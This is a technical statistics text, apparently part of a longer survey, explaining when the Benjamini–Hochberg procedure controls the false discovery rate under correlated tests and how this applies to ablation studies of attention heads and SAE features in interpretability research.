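| R is always just large enough to include the head: 1 for p-values up to 0.005, 2 for those up to 0.010, and so on | 0.005 · (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10) = 0.0146 |

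The first contribution is α/m, the amount that the proof for independent tests allows each true null. In the second case, a small p-value for the null head comes with many other small p-values, and the contribution falls. In the third, the number of rejections grows as the head's p-value grows, and the contribution nearly triples. BH therefore stays valid if a small p-value for a true null tends to come with small p-values elsewhere. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (Fithian and Lei, 2020) shows the same three patterns as areas under a curve.

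### The PRDS condition

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, turned this idea into an exact condition. Call a set D of possible p-value lists *increasing* if raising some of the p-values in a list never takes it out of D. The lists for which BH rejects fewer than five hypotheses form an increasing set, because raising p-values never adds rejections. The p-values have *positive regression dependence on a subset*, or PRDS, if for every true null i and every increasing set D

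P(p ∈ D | pᵢ = x) never decreases as x rises,

where p is the whole list of m p-values. In words, a higher p-value for a true null never makes it less likely that the list as a whole is high. The subset in the name is the set of true nulls. The condition fixes the p-value of one true null at a time, but D may involve every component, including those with real effects.

Later papers often replace "pᵢ = x" with "pᵢ ≤ x". *Two simple sufficient conditions for FDR control* (Blanchard and Roquain, 2008) shows that the "equal" version implies the "at most" version. If x < x′, the repetitions with pᵢ ≤ x′ are those with pᵢ ≤ x plus those with x < pᵢ ≤ x′. D is at least as likely in the added repetitions as in the original ones, so adding them cannot lower its probability. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) notes that the weaker "at most" version is enough for BH.

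### Why BH then keeps its level

BH rejects hypothesis i exactly when pᵢ ≤ αR/m. Write f(p) = αR/m for this cut-off and 1{...} for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Since 1/R = (α/m)/f(p),

FDR = Σᵢ E[1{pᵢ ≤ f(p)}/R] = (α/m) · Σᵢ E[1{pᵢ ≤ f(p)}/f(p)],

where i runs over the m₀ true nulls and repetitions without rejections count as 0. The Blanchard–Roquain inequality says that, for valid PRDS p-values, each of these expectations is at most 1 if the cut-off f never increases when p-values rise. BH's cut-off has this property, so FDR ≤ αm₀/m, the same bound as for independent tests.

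To prove the inequality for BH, let cᵣ = αr/m. The expectation for null i is the sum over r of P(pᵢ ≤ cᵣ and R = r)/cᵣ. Because P(pᵢ ≤ cᵣ) ≤ cᵣ, this is at most

Σᵣ P(R = r | pᵢ ≤ cᵣ).

Let Gᵣ = P(R ≤ r | pᵢ ≤ cᵣ) and G₀ = 0. Each term of the sum equals Gᵣ − P(R ≤ r − 1 | pᵢ ≤ cᵣ). The event R ≤ r − 1 is an increasing set, so under PRDS its probability does not fall when the condition pᵢ ≤ cᵣ₋₁ loosens to pᵢ ≤ cᵣ. The subtracted probability is at least Gᵣ₋₁, so the term is at most Gᵣ − Gᵣ₋₁. These differences add up to Gₘ = 1.

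The proof uses PRDS only for sets of the form "BH makes at most k rejections" and for p-values up to α. Benjamini and Yekutieli note this and describe PRDS as sufficient but not necessary.

Some variants of BH lack this guarantee. Storey's method, which divides α by an estimate of the share of true nulls, can exceed its target FDR under PRDS. The mirror threshold, which uses the number of p-values near 1 to estimate how many of those near 0 come from true nulls, can too. *Mirror and knockoff+ thresholds under dependence* (2026) gives a PRDS example where its FDR is above 0.15 at a target of 0.1. BH's guarantee also requires each p-value to be valid for its own component. If the p-values are valid only on average over components, like the compound p-values of the 2025 paper, BH's FDR can exceed α by a factor that grows like log m even under PRDS. This could happen if a researcher compares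 all features with one pooled null distribution when some features' scores vary much more than others'.

Positive dependence can make the number of false positives vary widely between studies without changing the FDR. If 100 heads have no effect and their p-values are always identical, BH at the 5% level reports all 100 in 5% of studies and none in the rest. With independent tests, it also reports at least one head in 5% of studies, but usually only one.

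### One-sided Gaussian tests

When the number of prompts is large, the test statistics of an ablation study are approximately jointly normal. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that one-sided tests of normal statistics are PRDS if every true null's statistic has a nonnegative correlation with every other statistic, including those of components with real effects.

The proof rests on a standard property of the normal distribution. Let the statistics have variance 1, let Tⱼ have mean μⱼ, and let rᵢⱼ be the correlation between Tᵢ and Tⱼ. If head i is a true null, then given Tᵢ = x the other statistics are still jointly normal, with means

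μⱼ + rᵢⱼx

and with variances and correlations that do not depend on x. Raising x therefore shifts each of the other statistics up, or leaves it where it was if rᵢⱼ = 0, and changes nothing else. With a correlation of 0.6, a null statistic of 2 raises the expected value of the other by 1.2. Larger statistics mean smaller one-sided p-values, so the p-values move together as PRDS requires.

Correlations between two components that both have real effects can be positive or negative, because the proof never conditions on the statistic of a false null. Benjamini and Yekutieli considered this useful for clinical trials that measure many outcomes on the same patients. A patient's general health pushes all outcomes in the same direction, which makes null outcomes positively correlated with the rest, while the treatment may create negative correlations among the outcomes it affects.

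The result for normally distributed test statistics also extends to t-statistics that share one estimate of the standard deviation, for α below 1/2. Ablation studies usually estimate a separate standard deviation for each head, so for them the normal result is a large-sample approximation.

### Why two-sided tests fall outside the argument

Two-sided p-values from correlated statistics can violate PRDS. A two-sided test gives a small p-value when Tᵢ is far above or far below zero, and these two cases shift a correlated statistic in opposite directions. Suppose head i has no effect, head j has a mean statistic of 3, and their correlation is 0.6. If Tᵢ = 0, head j passes a two-sided cut-off of 2 with probability 0.89. If |Tᵢ| = 2, then Tᵢ is equally likely to be 2 or −2. At Tᵢ = 2, the expected value of Tⱼ is 4.2 and head j passes with probability 0.997. At Tᵢ = −2, the expected value is 1.8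 and the probability is 0.40. The average probability is 0.70, so a lower p-value for head i makes a low p-value for head j less likely, which PRDS does not allow. A correlation of −0.6 gives the same probabilities.

Correlated two-sided tests can satisfy PRDS in special cases, so Fithian and Lei slightly overstate the problem when they write that any correlation makes such tests fail it. Benjamini and Yekutieli list exceptions, such as null statistics that have a suitable correlation matrix among themselves and are independent of all the non-null ones. In the one-factor model, the two-sided p-values of the true nulls also depend positively on one another, whatever the signs of their weights. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) uses this property, called positive regression dependence within nulls, which gives a weaker bound than PRDS.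 The problem in the example comes from the correlation between a null head and a head with an effect.

Simulations of small correlated families had long suggested that BH keeps the FDR at or below α in two-sided tests anyway, and the overview *Multiple testing* (2026) still says that BH often works in practice for two-sided p-values. However, *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) constructs correlated two-sided tests for which the FDR exceeds α, so no general proof can exist. *Dependence-Aware False Discovery Rate Control in Two-Sided Gaussian Mean Testing* (2025) replaces PRDS with a different positive-dependence condition and derives modified versions of BH from it, but these require a known correlation structure.

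### A weaker condition, and closed BH

PRDS demands something of every true null and every increasing set. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, points out that a condition on a single number is enough:

E[(1/m₀) · Σᵢ 1{pᵢ ≤ αR/m}/(αR/m)] ≤ 1,

where i again runs over the true nulls. This is the average of the expectations in the proof above, so some nulls may exceed 1 if others make up for it.

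For BH, the condition is weak because it restates the conclusion. By the FDR formula, the expectation equals the FDR divided by αm₀/m. A researcher therefore cannot check the condition on real data without knowing which nulls are true and how their test statistics are jointly distributed with the others. It is useful in simulations, where both are known. Goeman simulated 200 normal statistics with a common correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. In one-sided tests the expectation never exceeded 1, as PRDS implies. In two-sided tests it sometimes exceeded 1 but stayed below 1.1, and the FDR stayed below its nominal level of 0.05. All the correlations had one sign and all the real effects had the same size and direction, so the simulation provides little evidence about networks in which components oppose one another.

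The bound αm₀/m is below α whenever some nulls are false, so BH is stricter than it needs to be. Goeman's *closed BH* uses some of this slack. For every nonempty set S of hypotheses, it considers the possibility that S is exactly the set of true nulls, and computes

e_S = (1/|S|) · Σᵢ 1{pᵢ ≤ a}/a,

where i runs over S, |S| is the number of hypotheses in S, and the cut-off a depends on |S| and on the p-values. Closed BH reports a list only if, for every S, the share of the list that would be false is at most α · e_S. The actual set of true nulls, N, is one of these sets, so the FDP is at most α · e_N in every repetition. The cut-off never increases when p-values rise. Under PRDS the Blanchard–Roquain inequality therefore gives E[e_N] ≤ 1, and the FDR is at most α. In practice the algorithm needs to check only the possible sizes of S, from 1 to m.

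Closed BH never rejects fewer hypotheses than BH. One of Goeman's examples has seven p-values: 0.0143 (twice), 0.0292 (twice), 0.05, 0.094 and 0.1. At α = 0.05, BH rejects two hypotheses and closed BH rejects six, one of which has a p-value well above 0.05. For the ten heads in the earlier table, both procedures reject the same five. Head 6 has a p-value of 0.060. Closed BH would also reject it if its p-value were at most 0.05, whereas BH would require at most 0.030.

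Goeman also compared the two procedures on six datasets that statisticians often use as examples:

| Dataset | Hypotheses | BH, α = 0.05 | Closed BH, α = 0.05 | BH, α = 0.1 | Closed BH, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APSAC (heart-attack trial) | 15 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| NAEP (school tests) | 34 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Example from R's p.adjust | 50 | 20 | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| Example from R's fdrtool | 4,289 | 767 | 801 | 1,139 | 1,214 |
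| Van de Vijver (gene expression) | 4,919 | 1,340 | 1,412 | 1,728 | 1,856 |
| Golub (gene expression) | 7,128 | 1,249 | 1,275 | 1,605 | 1,688 |

In the three large datasets, closed BH gains 2 to 5% over BH at α = 0.05 and 5 to 7% at α = 0.1. BH rejects many hypotheses in all three. With fewer than √m rejections among m tests, the two procedures perform essentially the same, so a study needs at least 12 rejections among 144 heads, or 157 among 24,576 features, to gain much from closed BH.

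Closed BH's extra rejections also reduce its safety margin. If dependence raises Goeman's expectation for BH to 1.5 and half of the nulls are true, BH's FDR is 0.0375, still below the 0.05 target. If the corresponding expectation for closed BH is 1.5, Goeman's theorem guarantees only that its FDR is at most 0.075. Goeman leaves open whether closed BH is as robust as BH in practice. With either procedure, a researcher who reports only some of the rejections, such as the features easiest to interpret, loses the FDR guarantee.

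### Checking the condition for attention heads

Suppose a researcher tests whether removing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads lowers the log-probability of the correct answer. These are one-sided tests, so BH is valid if every head without an effect has nonnegative correlations with the other 143. Estimated correlations between ablation effects can refute this condition much more easily than they can confirm it.

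With 100 independent prompts and true correlations of zero, about half of the 10,296 estimates would be negative, and the lowest would probably be near −0.37, so an estimate of −0.3 is not by itself evidence against the condition. To show at 95% confidence that all the correlations are positive, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of pairs, every estimate would have to exceed about 0.42. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold would be about 0.14. PRDS also allows correlations of exactly zero, which no amount of data can distinguish from slightly negative ones.

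Only pairs with at least one true null matter for PRDS, and the researcher does not know which pairs those are. If 100 heads had no effect and 44 did, 9,350 of the 10,296 pairs would matter. A strong negative correlation between a head that supports the right answer and one that suppresses it is harmless when both have real average effects. But in the one-factor model, a null head with a nonzero weight must correlate negatively with one of any two heads whose weights have opposite signs. A single opposing head can therefore break PRDS for every null head with a weight of the other sign. Ahmad and colleagues measured slopes of both signs, which makes such heads plausible. The clinical-trial argument does not transfer, because poor health pushes a patient's outcomes in one direction, while a hard prompt need not push all ablation effects the same way.

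Choosing the direction of each test can partly remedy negative correlations. Testing whether removing a head *raises* the log-probability, rather than lowers it, flips the sign of the head's statistic and of its correlations with heads tested the other way. In a one-factor model, matching each head's test direction to the sign of its weight would make all the correlations nonnegative. The researcher would have to choose the directions using separate prompts, and the study would miss any head whose average effect is opposite to the chosen direction.

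For SAE features, the strict condition probably also fails slightly. Two features that never fire on the same token have a small negative correlation, and studies that compare activations between two groups of prompts usually use two-sided tests, which can also violate it. Without PRDS the proof no longer applies, but the FDR is not necessarily too high. For two negatively correlated normal statistics with both nulls true, Benjamini and Yekutieli note that the FDR exceeds α only very slightly at the usual levels.

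### Designs that guarantee PRDS

Sometimes we can tell from a study's design that its tests are PRDS, without estimating correlations. One of Benjamini and Yekutieli's examples is a trial that compares several treatments with a single control group. Each comparison subtracts the same control average, and if the treatment groups are independent, this is the only source of correlation. The correlations are then all positive, and one-sided tests are PRDS.

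An ablation study could copy this design by using a fresh set of prompts for each head and another for the unmodified model. With 100 prompts per set, this takes 14,400 ablated runs, as many as when all heads share 100 prompts, but it requires 14,500 independent prompts. The study also can no longer compare the same prompt with and without ablation, so differences in difficulty between prompts add noise to every estimated effect and may make small effects impossible to detect.

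Another design ranks each test score within a shared set of control scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied the problem of deciding which new data points come from a different distribution than a reference sample. With n reference, or calibration, points and a score that is high for unusual points, the *conformal p-value* of a new point is

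(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as its score)/(n + 1).

The p-values are dependent because they share the calibration set. If its scores are low, all the p-values tend to be small. Bates and colleagues proved that the p-values are PRDS, so BH controls the FDR. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) state the assumptions in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*: all points are independent, the true nulls have the same distribution as the calibration points, the score function is fixed beforehand, and no two scores are equal.

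Their proof adds one true null, point 1, to the calibration set. Its rank among the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1, even once the set of scores is known. For another point i, let Cᵢ be the number of scores in this enlarged set that are at least as high as point i's. Cᵢ does not depend on which member of the set is point 1, so the counts are independent of p₁. Computing pᵢ from Cᵢ means removing point 1, which lowers the count by one if point 1 scored at least as high as point i. A higher p₁ means a lower score for point 1, so the count drops for fewer of the other points. With the counts held fixed, every other p-value therefore rises or stays the same when p₁ rises, which gives PRDS.

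Two null p-values have a correlation of only 1/(n + 2), but many such correlations can have a large combined effect. Fisher's combination test, which pools all the p-values to test whether any null is false, assumes independence. Bates and colleagues found that when there are three times as many test points as calibration points, the test's false-positive rate at a nominal 5% level approaches 20.5% as the samples grow. BH still controls the false discovery rate at its nominal level in this setting.

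An interpretability researcher could try the same approach with a pool of control components, such as random directions in activation space. The proof would then require several things of the pool:

- A tested component without the property of interest must have a score with the same distribution as the controls' scores. If SAE features differ from random directions in how often they are active, for example, an irrelevant feature may still get a small p-value.
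- The scores of tested components and controls must all be independent. Scores computed on the same prompts usually are not, because the choice of prompts affects many of them at once. One can treat the prompts as fixed and draw the components at random, but the null hypothesis then says that a component comes from the same population as the controls. This differs from the marginal and interventional nulls.
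- The pool must be large. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so BH can reject r of m components only if n + 1 ≥ m/(αr). At α = 0.05, reporting a single head out of 144 takes at least 2,879 controls, and reporting ten takes 287. For 24,576 features, a single discovery takes 491,519 controls and a list of 100 takes 4,915.

The FDR guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues show that with 100 calibration points, the actual false-positive rate at a cut-off of 0.1 has a non-negligible chance of exceeding 0.15. A laboratory that reused such a calibration set would have the same excess in every study. Bates and colleagues also propose adjusted p-values that are valid with high probability for the particular calibration set in use, with some loss of power.

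## How far Benjamini–Hochberg can exceed its level under correlation

Many ablation studies probably fail PRDS, the positive-dependence condition under which BH is proved valid. Without any assumption about dependence, the FDR is proved to be at most α · m₀/m times 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m. At α = 0.05, if nearly all nulls are true, this bound is about 0.28 for 144 heads and 0.53 for 24,576 features. Shang and Guo (2026) point out in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure* that the p-values known to reach this bound are far from those that normally distributed test statistics produce. Ablation statistics are approximately normal when there are many prompts, so the question is how far BH can exceed its level for correlated normal statistics.

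### The two-sided conjecture and its disproof

Statisticians long thought that BH does not exceed its level under correlation when the tests are two-sided. Reiner-Benaim supported this in 2007 with simulations and partial proofs. In a 2010 review, Benjamini called the evidence "simutheoretical" and convincing, but noted that a full proof was missing. *On Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing of the Means* (2023) still described a "strong belief" among researchers that BH controls the FDR in these tests for any correlation matrix.

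Edgar Dobriban's *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* disproved this conjecture in July 2026. Dobriban gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro the definition of BH and asked it to prove or disprove the conjecture. After about 90 minutes, the model produced a counterexample, a proof and code for the numerical part, which he then checked.

The counterexample is a one-factor model in which all the test statistics share a standard normal variable Z, and independent noise brings each statistic's variance to 1.

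| Share of hypotheses | Status | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | true null | 0.3 Z + noise |
| 1% | real effect | 2.4 − 0.3 Z + noise |
| 3% | real effect | 4.4 − 0.72 Z + noise |

At α = 0.01, the FDR of BH exceeds 0.0104 once the number of hypotheses is large enough. The code proves this by dividing the values of Z from −5 to 5 into 1,000 intervals and computing a lower bound on the FDP in each, tracking every rounding error.

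Dobriban also simulated 100,000 datasets at each of three sizes: 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hypotheses. With 20,000 hypotheses, the estimated FDR was 0.01036 (95% interval 0.01016 to 0.01056). At the two smaller sizes, the intervals included the nominal level of 0.01, so those simulations do not show whether BH fails in smaller families. An FDR of 1.04% instead of 1% would make no practical difference, but the counterexample raised the question of how large the excess can get.

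Nobody has refuted the conjecture for two-sided normal tests when every null is true. In that case, the FDR is the probability that BH rejects anything, and *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (2026) proves that this probability cannot exceed α for some classes of correlation matrix.

### Why the false share rises

With very many hypotheses, the FDP in this model depends almost entirely on Z. Let τ be the p-value cut-off that BH ends up using, and let F(τ) be the share of null p-values below τ for the given Z. BH's cut-off is αR/m, so R = mτ/α. The number of false rejections is 0.96 · m · F(τ). Dividing gives

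FDP = 0.0096 · F(τ)/τ.

If the tests were independent, F(τ) would equal τ and the FDP would be 0.0096. With a shared factor, the ratio F(τ)/τ varies with both Z and the cut-off:

| Z | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.001 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 2 or −2 | 1.96 | 2.42 | 2.82 |
| 3 or −3 | 3.96 | 6.11 | 8.60 |

When Z is far from zero, it pushes all the null statistics away from zero together, and too many of them pass. When Z is near zero, too few pass. Both the excess and the shortfall are larger at stricter cut-offs.

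For any fixed cut-off, the ratios average to exactly 1 over repetitions because each p-value is valid. But BH's cut-off varies with the number of real effects BH detects, which in this model also depends on Z. At Z = 0, the cut-off is about 0.00027 and the FDP is 0.5%. At Z = 2, the average statistic of the stronger effects falls from 4.4 to 2.96, so BH detects far fewer of them. Its cut-off drops to about 0.0000004, where the excess of null p-values is larger, and the FDP is 3.4%. At Z = −2, the real effects are easier to detect, the cut-off is about 0.00033, and the FDP is 2.5%.

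Under this model, strict cut-offs therefore occur in the repetitions where they do the most harm. In the proof, values of Z above 2 occur in 2.3% of repetitions and contribute at least 0.0019 to the FDR. Values below −2 are equally common, but their proved contribution is only 0.0009.

The limit applies only to very large families of tests. At Z = 2, BH would reject only about one hypothesis in 25,000, so in a study of 20,000 tests it would often reject nothing.

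### Prompt difficulty as the shared factor

The one-factor model of ablation effects has the same form, with Z replaced by F, the scaled average difficulty of the study's prompts. The counterexample then describes a case where real effects shrink when the study happens to draw hard prompts, and the effects of heads with no average effect also vary with difficulty.

A network can resemble the counterexample even if its null heads have weights of different signs. Reversing the sign of a statistic leaves its two-sided p-value unchanged, so mixing weights of 0.3 and −0.3 among the nulls gives exactly the same FDR as using one sign throughout. For the same reason, a real effect can be positive or negative, as long as its statistic moves towards zero when F rises.

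It would need strong weights, though. A weight of −0.72 means that prompt difficulty explains 52% of the variance of a head's effect across prompts, and a weight of 0.3 means it explains 9%. In a study with 100 prompts, an average statistic of 4.4 means an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. With a weight of −0.72, the expected effect of such a head would change sign on any prompt more than about 0.6 standard deviations harder than average, which is 27% of prompts if difficulty is normally distributed.

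No published measurement shows a network with this combination of weights. Ahmad and colleagues found slopes of both signs, so one signal can strengthen some contributions and weaken others. Those slopes do not show how much of the variation between prompts one factor explains, or whether the real effects in a study mostly shrink together. A researcher could estimate both from a table of ablation effects by prompt.

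### Worst cases for normal test statistics

In *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, Lihua Lei looked for the largest possible excess, allowing any number of tests, any effects and any correlation matrix. For every level α between 0 and 1, BH's FDR exceeds α in some normal models. The table gives lower bounds on the worst-case FDR, with each bound's ratio to α in brackets.

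| Level α | Two-sided tests | One-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0136 (1.36) | 0.0183 (1.83) |
| 0.05 | 0.0629 (1.26) | 0.0810 (1.62) |
| 0.10 | 0.121 (1.21) | 0.152 (1.52) |
| 0.20 | 0.231 (1.16) | 0.280 (1.40) |

One-sided tests can do worse, but only if some true null correlates negatively with another component, since PRDS holds otherwise. For example, suppose head 1 has no effect and statistic T, while head 2 has a real effect and statistic 3.605 − T. At α = 0.05, BH rejects both hypotheses if both p-values are at most 0.05. Otherwise, it rejects only a hypothesis whose p-value is at most 0.025.

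- If T is at least 1.96, head 1's p-value is at most 0.025. Head 2's statistic is then at most 1.645, so its p-value is at least 0.05. BH rejects only the true null, and the FDP is 1. This has probability 0.025.
- If T is between 1.645 and 1.96, BH rejects both, and the FDP is 1/2. This also has probability 0.025.
- If T is below 1.645, BH does not reject the true null.

The FDR is 0.025 + 0.0125 = 0.0375. If the tests were independent, it would be at most 0.025, because half of the null hypotheses are true. Dependence raises the FDR to 1.5 times that bound, though still below 0.05, because the real effect goes undetected exactly when the null head's p-value is smallest.

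Lei extended this to very many tests. Give every null a small positive weight r on the factor F, and give the real effects a weight of −1. When F = y, the share of null statistics above a high cut-off c is about

exp(rcy − (rc)²/2)

times its usual value. For positive y this is largest at c = y/r, where it equals exp(y²/2). One can choose the sizes of the real effects so that BH's cut-off lands close to this worst point for every positive y. The FDP is then about α · exp(y²/2), up to a maximum of 1.

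At α = 0.05, the FDP is 0.08 when F = 1, 0.37 when F = 2, and 1 when F reaches about 2.45. When F is negative, the real effects are large, BH's cut-off is lenient, and the FDP is 0.05. Averaging the FDP over F gives the 0.081 in the table, of which 0.025 comes from negative values of F, 0.049 from values between 0 and 2.45, and 0.007 from larger values.

The two-sided construction is similar, except that all its correlations are positive. So when all correlations between ablation effects are positive, Benjamini–Hochberg stays within its level for one-sided tests but can exceed it for two-sided ones.

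For small α, the one-sided bound divided by α is approximately √(log(1/α)/π) + 1/2. This ratio has no upper limit as α shrinks, so no constant multiple of α bounds the FDR at all levels. But the ratio grows very slowly, and at α = 10⁻⁶ the bound is only about 2.7 times α. The ratio for two-sided tests grows half as fast. Lei also proved that no one-factor model can exceed these growth rates, and conjectured that no normal model can.

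These worst cases require huge families of tests. With a weight of 0.3 and F = 2, the worst cut-off is a statistic of about 6.7, or a one-sided p-value of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹. BH's smallest cut-off is α/m, so at α = 0.05 it needs nearly four billion tests to reach a p-value that small. For larger weights, the worst cut-off is less extreme, but the approximation above then becomes inaccurate. How much BH can exceed its level with 144 heads or 24,576 features is an open question.

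### If only the true nulls are positively dependent

To know how far the false discovery rate can exceed its level in a particular study, a researcher needs an upper bound rather than a lower bound on the worst case. Su (2018) proved an upper bound in *The FDR-Linking Theorem* that requires positive dependence only among the true nulls and allows any relation between them and the real effects. One-sided normal tests meet this condition if no two true nulls are negatively correlated. Two-sided tests meet it under any one-factor model, whatever the signs of the weights.

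The proof asks how bad the real effects could make things once the null p-values are known. Let q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ ... be the sorted p-values of the m₀ true nulls. If BH rejects V of them, the largest of these has a p-value of at least q_V, and it must be at or below BH's cut-off of αR/m. Therefore R ≥ m · q_V/α, and

FDP = V/R ≤ αV/(m · q_V) ≤ a · S,

where a = αm₀/m and S is the largest value of j/(m₀qⱼ) over all j. This bound contains no p-values of real effects.

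S is at least 1/x exactly when BH, applied to the true nulls alone at level x, rejects something. Under positive dependence this has probability at most x. The FDP also cannot exceed 1, so its average is at most the integral of min(1, a/s) for s from 0 to 1, which gives

FDR ≤ a + a · log(1/a).

Since a is at most α, the FDR at α = 0.05 is at most 0.05 + 0.05 × 2.996, or about 0.20, for any number of tests. If half of the null hypotheses are true, the limit is 0.117.

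Su showed that this limit is nearly reachable for small α and many tests, even if the nulls are independent. In that example, the real effects' p-values depend on the null p-values in whatever way makes the share of false discoveries as large as possible. The joint distribution is not normal, and ablation effects are unlikely to behave like this. For normal statistics with positively correlated nulls and one-sided tests, the worst-case false discovery rate at α = 0.05 lies between Lei's 0.081 and the limit of 0.20.

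If Su's condition holds, running BH at a level of about 0.0087 guarantees an FDR of at most 0.05. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which needs no such condition, runs BH at 0.0090 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and at 0.0047 for 24,576 SAE features. Su's bound therefore doesn't help with the heads, but it nearly doubles the level at which BH can run on the SAE features. Null heads with weights of both signs would violate the condition in one-sided tests.

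### When correlations fade with distance

The bounds so far concern the signs of the correlations or a single common factor. Shang and Guo instead number the tests from 1 to m and require correlations to fade as the numbers get further apart. Two tests k places apart may have a correlation, positive or negative, of at most

C/(log(k + e))^(1+ε)

in absolute value, for some positive constants C and ε, where e is about 2.718. They proved that the FDR of BH is then at most α times a factor that stays bounded as the number of tests grows, for one-sided and two-sided tests and for any pattern of real effects.

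Genetic variants along a chromosome and measurements over time have a natural order of this kind. Heads are ordered by layer, but their positions within a layer are arbitrary, and heads in distant layers can affect the output in similar ways. SAE features have no natural order. BH does not use the numbering, so a suitable order only has to exist, for example one that places similar features next to each other.

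With C = 1 and ε = 0.5, Shang and Guo's theorem can apply only if each component has correlations above 0.1 with at most about 200 others. Small groups of split features could meet this condition, but a factor that affects every component, such as prompt difficulty, violates it as the number of components grows. Shang and Guo list one-factor models with weights bounded away from zero among the cases their theorem does not cover.

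The computed factors are also large. For one-sided tests with α = 0.05, C = 0.01 and ε = 0.5, the table compares them with the factor for arbitrary dependence.

| Tests | Share of true nulls | Shang and Guo's factor | Factor for arbitrary dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 15.9 | 9.8 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 100 million | 100% | 15.7 | 19.0 |
| 100 million | 50% | 10.6 | 9.5 |
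| 100 million | 10% | 3.5 | 1.9 |

The new factor is smaller in only one row, where it still allows an FDR as high as 0.78. With C = 0.01, neighbouring tests may have a correlation of at most 0.007, so these figures describe tests that are almost uncorrelated. The theorem rules out an FDR that keeps growing with the number of tests under this kind of dependence, but it does not give a usable error rate. In Shang and Guo's simulations with all nulls true, the actual FDR at α = 0.1 was between 0.09 and 0.11.

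### How much the false share varies between studies

All of these results concern the FDR, which is the average FDP over repeated studies. Correlation can make the FDP in a single study very different from that average even when BH controls the FDR exactly, as in the earlier example of 100 null heads with identical p-values.

Even when some effects are real, the FDP in a single study can be far above the FDR. Suppose 20 heads have effects so strong that BH at level 0.05 always finds them, and 100 heads have no effect and share one p-value. When that p-value is above 0.05, BH reports only the 20 real heads, and the FDP is 0. When it is at most 0.05, which happens in 5% of studies, BH reports all 120 heads, and the FDP is 83%. The FDR is therefore 0.042, which is within the 0.05 level.

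Less extreme correlations have the same effect to a smaller degree. For a fixed cut-off t, the variance of the number of false reports V is

Var(V) = m₀t(1 − t) + the sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs of true nulls,

where each covariance is between two indicators that equal 1 when a null passes and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example of 100 null heads, half with weights of 0.6 and half with −0.6, an average of five pass an uncorrected 5% test. If the tests were independent, the standard deviation would be 2.2. With these weights it is about 4.8 for one-sided tests, where the negative correlations between the two halves cancel part of the variance, and about 6.2 for two-sided tests, where all the covariances are positive. Owen (2005), in *Variance of the number of false discoveries*, derived a variance formula that accounts for correlation in genetic studies and found the one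 for independent tests inadequate.

Kluger and Owen (2021), in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*, asked which correlations make the FDP itself vary. They call BH "bursty" when it usually makes no false discoveries but occasionally makes very many. In simulations with 22,283 tests, 10% of them with real effects, they ran BH at α = 0.1 under four correlation structures:

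- With correlations from a three-factor model that they fitted to gene-expression data on muscular dystrophy, the FDP was extremely bursty.
- With the same correlations divided by ten, it was moderately so.
- With independent blocks of 100 tests and a correlation of 0.5 within each block, the FDP was usually close to its target.
- With a correlation of 0.05 within the blocks, it was also close.

The FDR was below 0.1 in all four cases, so a check of the FDR alone would not have distinguished them.

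The strength of individual correlations is therefore a poor guide to the risk. If an SAE splits many concepts into small groups of strongly correlated features, and the groups are independent of one another, the errors in different groups largely average out, but the effect of a factor shared by all components does not, however many components there are. Kluger and Owen proved that, once the factor's value is fixed, the FDP for m tests settles near a value that depends on the factor, with random variation of order 1/√m. They found burstiness most alarming when a factor is present and the real effects are few compared with √m, which is only 12 for the heads of GPT-2 small. Researchers searching for a small circuit expect few real effects.

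Kluger and Owen suggest that estimating the factor and subtracting it from the statistics before running BH would reduce the bursts. Efron (2007) proposed estimating how spread out the null statistics are in the particular study and controlling the FDR given that spread. Both methods need enough true nulls to estimate the factor. Tens of thousands of features may include enough, but 144 heads, many of which may have real effects, provide much less information.

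The value of the factor F also depends on the prompts rather than the analysis. If several laboratories test the same model on the same 300 prompts, they share that value. An unlucky draw then produces similar false reports in all of them, and their agreement would look like replication. Only a new, independent draw of prompts gives the factor a new value.

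## Benjamini–Yekutieli and other corrections for unknown or known dependence

The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (BY) controls the false discovery rate under any dependence, so a researcher can use it without showing that ablation tests are positively dependent. It runs BH at the level α/hₘ instead of α, where hₘ = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m.

### Where the factor comes from

Suppose component i has no effect, so that it adds 1/R to the FDP whenever BH rejects it. Divide the range from 0 to α into m intervals of width α/m. If pᵢ falls in the k-th interval, BH can reject component i only if it rejects at least k components in total, so component i adds at most 1/k. A uniform p-value falls in each interval with probability α/m, so the average contribution is at most

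(α/m) · (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m) = αhₘ/m.

Valid p-values that tend to be larger than uniform ones can only lower this sum. Summing over the m₀ true nulls gives FDR ≤ αhₘm₀/m, so running BH at α/hₘ lowers the bound to αm₀/m. Both bounds hold under any dependence among the p-values.

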